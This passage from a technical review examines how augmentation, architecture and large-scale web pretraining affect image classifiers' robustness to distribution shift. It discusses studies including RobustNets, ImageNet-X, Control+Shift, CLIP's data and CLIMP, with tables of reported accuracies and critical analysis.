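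Miller and colleagues also offer a simple theory in which the data follow Gaussian distributions. In this model, the strength of the linear relation depends on how the shift changes the data's covariance, meaning how the features vary together. The theory correctly predicts that Gaussian noise is likely to disrupt the relation, but they present it only as a starting point.

### CIFAR-10 networks above the line

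Models well above the line are rare, which makes them hard to study. In 2022, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues released RobustNets, a collection of such models for CIFAR-10, with their paper *Models Out Of Line*. They trained each of three CNN designs (ResNet-18, VGG-16 and the eight-layer Conv8) with no augmentation, with AugMix or with Gaussian noise. They used several pruning methods to remove between 50% and 95% of the weights.

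They then fitted a separate line for each combination of design and augmentation type, using the differently pruned networks as the points. The table gives the average R² over the three designs.

| Test images | No augmentation | AugMix | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, new photographs | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Changes of brightness | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Defocus blur | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
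| Gaussian noise | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.94 |

Clean accuracy predicts accuracy on new photographs well, whatever the augmentation. It predicts accuracy on blurred or noisy images well only when the training images have a mix of coarse and fine detail similar to that of the test images, and accuracy on the corrupted images is also higher in those cases. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues acknowledge that gaining robustness this way requires some idea of what the test images will look like.

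One group of pruning methods, which selects weights from a randomly initialised network, made networks more robust to corruptions of fine detail. Among these networks, those with higher accuracy on clean images tended to have lower accuracy on images with Gaussian noise. The effect of pruning depended on the network design, the pruning method and the corruption. The study is correlational, so it does not identify what makes these networks robust.

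### Whether architecture moves a model off the line

Without augmentation, Conv8 and VGG-16 had higher effective robustness than ResNet-18 on several corruptions of medium and fine detail. Unlike ResNet-18, they have no shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past it. Augmentation reduced the differences among the three designs, partly removing an advantage that came from architecture.

The convolutional networks that Wang, Bai and colleagues modified with large patches are a clearer case on ImageNet, because they improved on corruptions and renditions while their clean accuracy fell slightly. Structural changes can therefore move a network off the line relating clean accuracy to accuracy under shift, on the same shifts where augmentation does.

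Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found a similar division between test sets when they compared 28 standard ImageNet models with 5 robust ones, most of which used augmentation. Clean accuracy explained essentially all the variation on ImageNetV2 and 97% on ObjectNet, but only 60% on ImageNet-R and 61% on ImageNet-Sketch. This left little for architecture or augmentation to explain on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, which contain new photographs of ordinary objects.

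Models pretrained on captioned images are the main exception, and their architectures vary. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022) looked for accurate models that keep at least 90% of their clean accuracy under natural shifts, which is a different test from comparing models with the line. Only three passed, all pretrained on captioned images. Two are vision transformers and the third is an EfficientNet, a type of CNN. The only one with results on artificial shifts kept just 68% of its clean accuracy on them. A model can therefore be robust to natural shifts but not to artificial ones, or the reverse.

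More recent comparisons also find that the effect of architecture depends on training. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), a vision transformer trained from scratch averaged 50.6% on real-world datasets, below a ResNet-18's 53.9%. With pretraining, the transformer led by 70.9% to 61.6%. These accuracies are not adjusted for in-distribution accuracy, so the pretrained transformer may lead simply because it is a better classifier overall. *CNS-Bench* finds that the ranking of models can change with the severity of a shift, even for a plain change of contrast, and an average over severities hides such changes.

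## Studies that vary many factors at once

An experiment on one network and a few test sets cannot show how often a result changes with the dataset, the training recipe or the kind of shift. Five broader studies, some with tens of thousands of models, give a better idea, but most have less control over what differs between two networks.

### Nine architectures on 36 datasets

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet, which means they continued training them on a new dataset. They grouped 36 datasets into ten tasks. Datasets within a task share labels but come from different sources, such as photographs and sketches. Fine-tuning on one dataset and testing on another gave 172 pairs, and they fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks in total.

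Wenzel and colleagues trained every architecture with standard augmentation, RandAugment and AugMix. They updated either the whole network or only its last layer, and used either the full dataset or at most 100 or 10 images per class.

With the full datasets, AugMix and RandAugment lowered OOD error by an average of 1.99 points compared with standard augmentation. They lowered error on artificially corrupted images by 6.63 points, and the change on ordinary test images (0.11 points) was not significant. This fits the earlier evidence that augmentation helps more against corruptions than against most natural shifts. With 10 images per class, the two methods lowered OOD error by 2.34 points and error on ordinary test images by 2.10.

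Updating the whole network worked better on most tasks with the full dataset. With only 10 images per class, training just the last layer worked better on 40% of the tasks.

Architecture seems to matter more. Average OOD error ranged from 36.4% for DeiT to 44.3% for DenseNet-169, an older CNN. But 4.4 points of that 7.9-point gap were already present on ordinary test images. The ranking of architectures also changed between tasks, as these OOD errors from Wenzel and colleagues show.

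| Task | DeiT | Swin | ViT-B | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 33.3% | 39.3% | 41.5% | 49.9% | 52.3% |
| VLCS (four collections of photographs) | 32.8% | 35.0% | 34.1% | 32.5% | 36.5% |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras in new places) | 28.9% | 28.2% | 33.4% | 32.8% | 36.4% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides from a new hospital) | 15.6% | 13.7% | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% |
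| RxRx1 (microscope images of cells) | 93.9% | 90.5% | 96.6% | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| Average over all 172 pairs | 36.4% | 37.1% | 38.4% | 40.6% | 44.3% |

DeiT scores 16.6 points higher than the ResNet-50 on PACS, where the style of the images changes, but the two are level on VLCS, which contains only photographs. The change in style doesn't fully explain DeiT's lead, which is 9.0 points on Office-Home and only 4.6 on DomainNet, although both also mix photographs with art. The differences on Camelyon17 are mostly within the margin of error.

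The overall average depends heavily on the SVIRO task, a set of simulated car interiors whose ten datasets supply 90 of the 172 pairs. Weighting the ten tasks equally raises all the errors but leaves these five networks in the same order.

### What ready-made weights hide

The 7.9 points for architecture is the gap between the best and worst of nine networks, while the 2 points for augmentation is the average effect of changing the augmentation late in training, so the two figures are not comparable. DeiT had already trained on ImageNet with heavy augmentation before the study began, so any lasting benefit from that training is also counted as an effect of its architecture.

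The networks also differ in size and pretraining data. This DeiT has more than three times as many parameters as the ResNet-50, and ViT-B was pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k. Fine-tuning thousands more copies would measure the gaps between networks more precisely, but each architecture would still have its own pretraining recipe. Wenzel and colleagues warn of this and draw no firm conclusion about architecture.

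Their results on augmentation and fine-tuning strategy are more reliable, because they tested every architecture with every option. The study's breadth also let them test whether corrupted images are a useful stand-in for natural shifts. Error on corrupted images had an average rank correlation of 0.44 with OOD error, but only 0.01 after they adjusted for error on ordinary images. Accuracy on a different shifted dataset better predicted which model would do well.

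### Which methods help on which type of shift

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, trained more than 85,000 models and sorted the shifts by how they arise. They describe an image by its label, such as its shape, and by another attribute, such as its colour. The training set has some joint distribution of the two:

$$p_{\text{train}}(\text{label}, \text{attribute}) = p_{\text{train}}(\text{label} \mid \text{attribute})\;p_{\text{train}}(\text{attribute})$$

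Every combination is equally common in the test set. A spurious correlation changes the first factor, as when nearly all the hearts in training are red. Low-data drift and unseen data shift both change the second factor. For example, red shapes are rare in training under low-data drift and absent under unseen data shift.

Wiles and colleagues compared 19 methods on six datasets, with five random seeds for each setting.

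| Type of shift | Most helpful overall | Also helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Learned augmentation (CycleGAN) | Standard ImageNet augmentation, pretraining |
| Low-data drift | Pretraining on ImageNet | CycleGAN, standard augmentation, most domain generalization methods |
| Unseen data shift | Pretraining, standard augmentation | CycleGAN, DANN, other augmentations |

CycleGAN learns to change one attribute of an image while keeping the rest, so it can turn a red heart blue. The altered images supply combinations that are missing from training data with a spurious correlation, but the method requires training images with known attributes. Domain generalization methods are designed to make a network's features independent of the attribute. DANN, for example, trains the features so that a second network cannot predict the attribute from them. Such methods rarely did much better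 than ordinary augmentation.

Results differed greatly between datasets, which these rankings don't show. Under the unseen data shift, pretraining was best on the four datasets of simple shapes and toys. Augmentation or DANN was best on Camelyon17, and a vision transformer or a plain fully connected network was best on iWildCam. Elsewhere, the transformer often did worse than the ResNets, and deeper ResNets were only sometimes better than shallow ones.

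The individual operations in RandAugment were just as inconsistent. Colour changes were essential on two of the shape datasets but reduced accuracy on Camelyon17, which is surprising because staining differs between hospitals. Wiles and colleagues argue that augmentation works when it reproduces real variation in images, and that otherwise the network wastes capacity on learning to ignore irrelevant changes. Random colour changes may be a poor imitation of differences in staining. The choice of label also mattered, since every method was almost perfect when the task was to name the colour of an unseen shape instead of the shape of an object in an unseen colour.

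Wiles and colleagues partly avoided the problem with ready-made weights by training most of their networks from scratch. But they tested augmentation only on ResNets and compared architectures separately, so the study can't show whether a transformer gains more from augmentation than a CNN does.

### Sixteen kinds of variation in ImageNet

Average accuracy doesn't show what causes a model's errors. For *ImageNet-X*, Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) had people annotate all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and 12,000 training images. Annotators compared each image with three typical images of its class, those a ResNet-50 classified correctly with the most confidence, and marked which of sixteen factors differed. The factors include pose, background, lighting, size, texture, being partly hidden by another object, and subcategory, such as an unusual breed of dog. Annotators also described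 the main difference in words, and Idrissi and colleagues used these descriptions to select one top factor per image.

The analysis compares the error on images with a given factor to the overall error:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1-\text{accuracy on images with the factor}}{1-\text{overall accuracy}}$$

A model that handles all factors equally well has a ratio of 1 for every factor. One vision transformer was 84% accurate overall, but its ratios for texture, hidden objects and subcategory were 2.02 to 2.11. It misclassified about a third of the images with those factors, compared with 16% of all images.

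Idrissi and colleagues studied 2,200 models and found similar weaknesses regardless of architecture, training procedure or whether the models learned from labels. In a closer comparison of 209 models, those with the same overall accuracy had nearly the same accuracy on each factor. Training on more data raised accuracy across the factors, but methods such as CutMix and AutoAugment made no significant difference. They conclude that researchers should focus more on training data and augmentation and less on architecture.

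The evidence on architecture is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Most of the 209 models were convolutional and only a few were vision transformers. Some factors are also rare. Pose is the top factor for 15,031 images, but the presence of several objects is the top factor for only 41, so one image changes accuracy on that factor by 2.4 points. Shared weaknesses may partly reflect wrong labels, because good models did badly on the same factors where ImageNet's labels were least reliable. The images are from ImageNet's ordinary validation set, so the study measures robustness to variation within ImageNet and not to a new distribution.

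### Spillover between factors

Idrissi and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s for 80 epochs with the same optimizer and image order, varying only the strength of one augmentation and the random seed. Each augmentation lowered the error ratio for some factors and raised it for others, often seemingly unrelated ones, an effect they call spillover.

| Stronger augmentation | Error ratio falls for | Error ratio rises for |
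|---|---|---|
| Random crops | Pose, partial view, pattern | Subcategory, small objects, background |
| Colour changes | Colour, darker images, large objects | Pose |
| Blur | Texture, subcategory, colour | Pose |

Some of these effects make sense. A crop often shows only part of an object and usually enlarges it, so it helps train the model for partial views but not for small objects. It is less clear why colour changes should affect robustness to pose. The effect is only a few hundredths in the error ratio, but pose is the most common factor.

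A factor's ratio can rise even when the network makes fewer errors on that factor. Suppose half the images differ in colour and half in pose, and a network misclassifies 20% of each. If augmentation cuts the error to 10% for colour and 18% for pose, the overall error falls to 14%, and the ratio for pose rises from 1 to 1.29 (18/14). Nearly every image has exactly one top factor, so the ratios, weighted by how common each factor is, must average about 1, and some must rise if others fall.

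Idrissi and colleagues describe their result as a loss of robustness to pose, but the ratios show only that pose accounts for a larger share of the remaining errors. Yin and colleagues' experiment with noise training is stronger evidence of a harmful side effect, because accuracy itself fell on foggy images.

### Shifts of adjustable strength

Natural test sets usually give no measure of how far they are from the training set. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, solved this by generating both sets with a diffusion model, which turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into an image. They drew the training codes from one region and the test codes from another that partly overlaps it. They define the strength of the shift as the share of the test region that lies outside the training region:

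$$\mathcal{I} = 1 - \frac{|S_{\text{train}} \cap S_{\text{test}}|}{|S_{\text{test}}|}$$

In a setup called overlap shift, the training and test regions are each half of a high-dimensional sphere. The two halves start in the same place, and the test half then turns away. After a turn of 45°, a quarter of the test half lies outside the training half, and after 90° half of it does. The images still look like ordinary CIFAR-10 or ImageNet pictures, but classifiers steadily lose accuracy as the angle grows.

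The true shift is probably larger than these shares suggest. The procedure takes the midpoint between a random code and the centre of the half-sphere. In 3,072 dimensions, almost every random code is nearly at a right angle to that centre, so the midpoints cluster about 45° from it instead of filling the half-sphere evenly. The angle still orders the shifts from mild to severe.

Friedman and Chowers compared four classifiers on overlap shift. From weakest to strongest inductive bias, they were a support vector machine (an older method with no built-in knowledge of images), MLP-Mixer (a network of fully connected layers applied to patches), a vision transformer and a small ResNet. Robustness increased with the strength of the bias, and Friedman and Chowers call a strong bias crucial for this kind of shift.

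In their experiment on the amount of data, doubling the number of training images from the same region of the latent space made almost no difference to the ResNet's robustness, while training on images from the whole space made it completely robust. More data helped only if it covered the region missing from the original training set. If the data cannot cover that region, the network has to rely on its built-in assumptions or on augmentation.

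They tested augmentation on a different shift, in which the test region grows beyond the training half. RandAugment raised every network's accuracy and slowed its decline, but accuracy still dropped by around 10%. They suggest that augmentation helps by widening the range of images seen in training.

A comparison of four classifiers trained on only 50,000 images is still limited support for the word "crucial." Gunasekar's transformer was also far behind the CNNs on a dataset of that size until heavy augmentation closed most of the gap. Friedman and Chowers do not report whether RandAugment would help a transformer as much on overlap shift.

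### Fine-tuning for robustness to perturbations

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (August 2025) addresses the narrower problem of fine-tuning a pretrained network on a small dataset so that it withstands perturbations. All the training uses adversarial images. The tests use clean images, three kinds of adversarial image and common corruptions, but no natural shifts.

The study tests every combination of 40 pretrained networks, two loss functions, three ways of fine-tuning and six datasets, for a total of 1,440 combinations and 7,200 accuracy measurements. The networks cover 19 architectures, including CNNs, transformers and hybrids of the two, and have between 5 and 90 million parameters.

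ConvNeXt-B, pretrained with labels on ImageNet-22k, came first with an average accuracy of 66% (a total of 19.79 out of a possible 30). CoAtNet-2, a hybrid, came second with 62%. A hybrid also did best among the smallest networks, with 53%. The fine-tuning method mattered much more than the difference between the top two networks. The 66% came from updating the whole network for 50 epochs. The best average was about 41% with 5 epochs and 43% with only the last layer trained.

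A design that crosses the factors can also reveal interactions. Networks pretrained on adversarial images took the top three places when fine-tuning was short or limited to the last layer, but none ranked above ninth after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. The loss also interacted with architecture. Classic adversarial training computes the loss on the perturbed image alone, while TRADES uses the clean image and adds a penalty if the perturbation changes the prediction. TRADES was better for CNNs and hybrids but made little difference for transformers. A study that used only one loss could therefore have reached a different conclusion about how CNNs compare with transformers.

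The three best networks in Wenzel and colleagues' study were all transformers. That study tested natural shifts and did not include ConvNeXt, so its results may not conflict with ConvNeXt-B's win in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*. ConvNeXt-B was the only convolutional design among the largest networks in the *Guide*, so its win is little evidence about CNNs in general. The *Guide* tuned each network within a fixed computing budget, which allowed fewer tuning attempts for slower networks. It used the same ordinary augmentation throughout, so it cannot show how much different augmentation would have changed the ranking.

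## Pretraining on large web datasets

Most of the networks described so far were trained on ImageNet or smaller datasets. Many current classifiers are instead pretrained on hundreds of millions or billions of images from the web. With that much data, a network might learn the priors that convolution builds in, and the images may already contain more variation than augmentation could produce. The choice between architectural priors and augmentation would then matter much less.

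### What makes CLIP robust

The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images and released in 2021. It consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that does the same for a text. Its training is contrastive, meaning that it pulls each image's vector towards that of its own caption and pushes it away from the other captions in the batch. For image i in a batch of N pairs, the loss is

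$$\ell_i = -\ln\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

Here s_ij is the similarity between image i and caption j, and τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. A second term does the same for each caption. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing the photograph's vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picking the closest, so it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

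Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, but OpenAI's CLIP models lose only about 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco et al., 2022) tested five possible reasons for this difference: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the phrases used at test time, and the contrastive loss. Taori et al. and Miller et al. had already ruled out the number of images by showing that training on a random subset does not change effective robustness.

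To test whether captions improve robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. This text contains the class name for 94% of the images. They then trained ResNet-50s on these images, using either the captions with a contrastive loss or ordinary class labels. The networks trained on captions stayed close to the line for standard ImageNet models, so captions alone had not made them more robust. However, these networks were far less accurate than OpenAI's models, with the best one reaching 31.5% on ImageNet and 24.0% on ImageNetV2.

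Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the varied images and removing most of the language. They used SimCLR to train a network on 15 million Flickr images without their captions, then searched the captions for ImageNet class names and used the matches as labels for fine-tuning. This network did about as well as one trained with CLIP's method, without any language model. They conclude that the variety of the training images causes nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers use images from the web without having anyone label them.

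Fang and colleagues do not include augmentation among their five candidate explanations for CLIP's robustness. They rule out architecture based on OpenAI's finding that neither the design nor the size of the network affected CLIP's robustness. That finding concerns effective robustness, so a better architecture could still raise OOD accuracy by raising clean accuracy.

### How many images augmentation is worth

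In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) estimated that augmentation can make up for a tenfold difference in dataset size. They trained vision transformers with 28 combinations of augmentation, weight decay and regularization (randomly switching off units and layers during training). The best models trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images were about as accurate as the same models trained without augmentation or regularization on ImageNet-21k, which is roughly ten times larger. With longer training, augmented models on ImageNet-21k matched or beat earlier ones trained on a Google dataset of 300 million images.

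These gains require computation. Training on fewer images with augmentation took about as much as training on more images without it. When Steiner and colleagues trained on ImageNet-21k for only 30 epochs, which takes about as long as 300 epochs on ImageNet, augmentation and regularization made all but the largest models less accurate. With 300 epochs on ImageNet-21k, they helped more of the models but still hurt the smaller ones. Augmentation seems to help once a network is large enough, and trains for long enough, to start memorising its images, which happens later with a bigger dataset.

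The tenfold figure also describes clean accuracy, not robustness, and even for clean accuracy it did not hold for every use. With equal computation, models pretrained on ImageNet-21k did clearly better on a group of 19 other tasks, but the difference on ImageNet was much less clear.

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, measured how the value of augmentation changes with the size of the dataset and with the test. They trained ResNet-18s on subsets of CINIC-10, a collection of about 194,000 small images in CIFAR-10's ten classes, and fitted a curve of accuracy against the number of images, x. With one curve for augmented training and one for unaugmented training, the number of extra images that an augmentation is worth is

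$$v(x) = f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(f_{\text{aug}}(x)\big) - x$$

If a network trained on 50,000 images with augmentation is as accurate as one trained on 120,000 without it, the augmentation is worth 70,000 extra images. The table shows results for 48,000 original images. Each figure is the number of images needed to reach the same accuracy without augmentation, divided by 48,000. Figures of 4 or more are extrapolations.

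| Augmentation | CINIC-10, same source | CIFAR-10, slight shift | CIFAR-10-C, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | 1.88 | 1.66 | 0.63 |
| Flips and crops | 3.79 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| Blur | 0.76 | 1.40 | No number is enough |
| AugMix | 1.14 | 3.31 | No number is enough |
| TrivialAugment | 2.12 | 4.78 | No number is enough |
| TrivialAugment, flips and crops | 4.00 | 7.60 | No number is enough |

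On images from the same source, flips and crops improve accuracy as much as having nearly four times the data, but on corrupted images they lower it. AugMix helps little on images from the original source, but on corrupted images the fitted curve for unaugmented training never reaches AugMix's accuracy, however many images are added. The figures in the last column are extreme partly because they express accuracy differences as numbers of images. Adding CINIC-10 images hardly improves accuracy under corruption, so a small difference in accuracy converts into a huge difference in images. Blur also resembles some of the test corruptions.

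The benefit of augmentation also depends on dataset size. When the test images came from the same source as the training images, TrivialAugment helped most at around 50,000 original images. Its benefit then fell quickly, because its distorted pictures are unlike the real ones. Flips produce realistic pictures, and according to the fitted curves they would keep helping up to about 350,000 images. Geiping and colleagues also found that augmentation leads to flatter minima, but that this effect disappears as the dataset grows. At large scale, augmentation helps mainly by widening the range of training images, which is useful when the test images are shifted.

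They compared flip augmentation with three ways of building mirror symmetry into the network. Augmentation did better on small and medium datasets, but the built-in versions caught up as the data grew. This result may be compatible with that of Hölzl and colleagues, who found that the gain from built-in rotation shrank as the data grew. Hölzl and colleagues measured the gain in points of accuracy over a network without augmentation, and on a large dataset even a small gain in accuracy equals the gain from adding many images.

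Geiping and colleagues' extra images all come from the original source, so their conclusion that "no number is enough" does not apply to a web collection, which adds different kinds of images. Like Fang and colleagues, though, they found that more images of the same kind did little for robustness, while a wider range of images did a lot.

### Separating data, size and architecture

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 published models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their altered test images include ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, changes of colour, new backgrounds and geometric patterns laid over the picture. For ImageNet-C they report neither accuracy nor mCE, but the share of its clean accuracy that a model loses:

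$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}-\text{acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}}$$

The share of accuracy lost under corruption can make a weak classifier look good. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 loses 35.6% of its accuracy and a ViT-B/16 trained without labels on ImageNet loses 35.5%, but their clean accuracies are 59.6% and 75.9%. Under corruption, CLIP is therefore right about 38% of the time and the ViT-B/16 about 49%.

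Many of the 36 models differ in several ways, but some groups differ mainly in one way. The table shows their relative losses on ImageNet-C, where lower is better.

| Main difference | Held roughly constant | Relative loss | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B 21.7%, DFN-2B 22.0%, OpenAI 24.8%, MetaCLIP (2.5 billion) 24.9%, MetaCLIP (400 million) 28.9% | 7.2 |
| Dataset | CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI 35.6%, LAION-2B 37.5%, LAION-400M 38.4% | 2.8 |
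| Architecture | ImageNet-21k, 198 million parameters | Swin V2-L 16.4%, ConvNeXt-L 19.9% | 3.5 |
| Training method | ImageNet-21k, base-size ViT | BEiT 18.9%, ordinary supervised 25.1% | 6.2 |
| Size | DINOv2's 142 million images | 23 million parameters 28.3%, 87 million 19.3%, 306 million 11.4%, 1.1 billion 9.6% | 18.7 |

Model size has by far the largest effect, but it is not an architectural prior, because the large and small DINOv2 models have the same built-in assumptions about images. Comparing Swin V2 with ConvNeXt comes closer to testing priors. The gap between those two is smaller than the gap between the best and worst datasets for ViT-L/14, and it comes from one pair of models. Swin V2 used 384-pixel images, while Zimmerli and colleagues list no image size for ConvNeXt.

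The number of images does not explain the differences between datasets. Training on OpenAI's 400 million images gave almost the same result as training on MetaCLIP's 2.5 billion, and a much better result than training on MetaCLIP's 400 million. How the developers selected the images probably matters, although the models also differ in training details.

A regression over all 36 models gives a similar result. When data is considered alone, a tenfold increase is associated with a 3.16-point drop in average loss across all types of alteration. But larger models tend to have more training data (correlation 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in data was associated with a drop of only 0.46 points, compared with 12.53 points for a tenfold increase in model size. The fit is observational, and it counts a billion uncurated web images the same as a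 billion carefully chosen ones.

They also suggest that Swin-L's architecture and training make up for a small dataset, since the model loses only 17.4% on ImageNet-C and they list it as trained on ImageNet alone. That listing is doubtful, because Swin's developers released Swin-L with pretraining on ImageNet-21k.

### CLIP with a ResNet or a transformer

OpenAI trained several versions of CLIP on the same captioned images, so the dataset can't explain differences between them. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann et al., 2025) tested these versions in six domains: street scenes, food, industrial parts, medical scans, faces and satellite images. The language model GPT-4o chose suitable corruptions for each domain from a fixed list, such as rain for street scenes and clouds for satellite images.

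Their mCE divides each model's error by a CLIP ViT-L/14's instead of AlexNet's, so it is not comparable with the usual ImageNet-C scores. The averages below give the six domains equal weight.

| CLIP version | Clean accuracy, average | mCE, average | mCE, industrial parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 68% | 1.40 | 1.05 |
| ResNet-101 | 69% | 1.34 | 0.83 |
| ViT-B/32 | 73% | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74% | 1.18 | 0.98 |
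| ViT-L/14 | 76% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ViT-L/14 with QuickGELU | 80% | 0.87 | 0.74 |

The transformers make fewer errors on average, but they also have higher clean accuracy and more parameters; an ordinary ResNet-101 has about half as many as a ViT-B/16. OpenAI also released larger CLIP ResNets, which would have made a fairer comparison, but Koddenbrock and colleagues did not include them. On industrial parts, the ResNet-101 beats both ViT-B models and the ViT-L/14 baseline, but it is also more accurate than those three on clean images of these parts, so this is not clear evidence of a more robust architecture either.

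The last two rows suggest a technical problem. Switching the activation function to QuickGELU lowers the average mCE by 0.13, almost as much as the 0.16 difference between ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16. OpenAI trained its ViT-L/14 with QuickGELU, so the "baseline" may be the same weights running with an activation function they were not trained with. In the study's separate comparison of CLIP with other models, ViT-L/14 has a clean accuracy of 97% on medical scans. The QuickGELU version here matches that, but the baseline reaches only 85%. If the ViT-B models also ran with the wrong function, the table understates their performance.

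### Whether architecture can outweigh data

In *CLIMP*, Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (January 2026) made a stronger claim for architecture. They replaced CLIP's image network with VMamba and its text network with a Mamba language model. VMamba had already done well on some shifted tests after training on ImageNet. They trained the combined model and several transformer versions for 10 epochs on the same 12 million captioned images. All the image networks had about 86 million parameters and were pretrained on ImageNet.

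The best CLIMP model averaged 35.2% across five ImageNet variants, and the best transformer, RoPE-ViT, averaged 33.2%. The table compares RoPE-ViT with the CLIMP model that uses the Mamba-2 language model.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE-ViT | 40.7% | 34.4% | 47.8% | 16.3% | 27.4% | 40.1% |
| CLIMP, Mamba-2 | 43.5% | 37.0% | 46.6% | 15.6% | 27.0% | 49.8% |

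Nearly all of CLIMP's lead comes from ImageNet-O. Without it, this version's lead falls to 0.1 points. (Its five scores average 35.2%, although the paper lists 34.8%.) The version with the older Mamba-1 language model still leads by about 0.5 points. CLIMP's 2.6-point lead on ImageNetV2 is about the same as its lead on ImageNet, and it trails slightly on renditions, sketches and ImageNet-A despite its higher clean accuracy. CLIMP shows little sign of effective robustness on these four tests.

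ImageNet-O is an odd test to include in such an average. It contains images of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those classes. It is meant to test whether a model can tell that an object is unfamiliar, for example by being less confident. No ImageNet label is correct for these images, and the main text of *CLIMP* does not explain which label counts as correct in its top-1 accuracy. If it is the class the ResNet-50 chose, a high score means that the model often makes the same mistakes as the ResNet-50.

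The claim that architecture can outweigh data depends on ImageNet-O. Both CLIMP models score higher on it than a CLIP ViT-B/16 that was trained on LAION-2B, a dataset 167 times larger than CLIMP's, and scores 42.3%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, training on the larger dataset gives much better results. Zimmerli and colleagues measured 63.7% for a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B, about 20 points more than CLIMP.

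To support their claim, Shabtay and colleagues also took a ViT already trained on 400 million captioned images and gave it the same further training as the other networks. It averaged 25.7% on 28 classification datasets, compared with 29.6% for the better CLIMP model. However, the further training may have undone some of the benefit of the larger dataset. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during fine-tuning.

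The language models also differ between CLIMP and its rivals, which used LLaMA. Shabtay and colleagues tested other pairings on the 28 datasets.

| Text network | RoPE-ViT | VMamba |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 27.3% | 26.1% |
| Mamba-2 | 27.4% | 26.9% |
| Mamba-1 | 28.1% | 29.6% |

When the compared models use the same text network, VMamba performs better only if that network is Mamba-1. Its advantage therefore depends on that pairing, not on the image architecture alone.

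VMamba has a strong prior about the arrangement of an image. In a small CIFAR-10 experiment by Shabtay and colleagues, this prior helped slightly on intact images but did a lot of harm when the patches were shuffled. A three-layer VMamba reached 69.3% accuracy on the intact images, compared with 67.5% for a ViT of similar size. After shuffling, VMamba fell to 46.4% and the ViT to 59.7%.

The CLIMP paper predicts that the model's advantages will persist at larger scale because its accuracy was still rising at 12 million images. But its lead over RoPE-ViT on ImageNet fell from 5.6 points for the smallest models to 2.8 for the largest. The prediction remains untested, since OpenAI's original CLIP dataset was more than 30 times the size of CLIMP's.

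### Test images that resemble the training data

A sketch is out of distribution for a network trained only on photographs, but the web is full of sketches, paintings and cartoons. A web-trained model may therefore do well on ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-R only because its training data included many such pictures. Zimmerli and colleagues' results are consistent with this objection. The table again shows the share of clean accuracy that each model loses.

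| Network | Training images | Loss on ImageNet-C | Loss on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k, 14 million | 25.1% | 50.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B, 2 billion from the web | 33.3% | 15.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, 14 million | 19.9% | 32.6% |

Pretraining on web data cuts the ViT-B/16's accuracy loss on renditions by more than two thirds, but the web-trained model loses more accuracy under corruption than the one trained on ImageNet-21k, so the gain does not appear to be a general improvement in robustness. The web-trained model also learned from captions rather than labels, but experiments by Fang and colleagues suggest that the images matter more than the captions.

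Zimmerli and colleagues conjecture that large datasets include artistic images but usually lack noise, blur and weather effects, though they did not examine the training images. Their explanation conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding that web collections do contain noisy and blurred images. These images may be too rare, or too mildly corrupted, to protect a model against the strongest corruptions in ImageNet-C.

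Stylistic overlap with the pretraining data is a less convincing explanation for CLIP's smaller accuracy drop on ImageNetV2. That set contains ordinary photographs, and ImageNet models are also trained on many ordinary photographs, so web data doesn't add a missing style.

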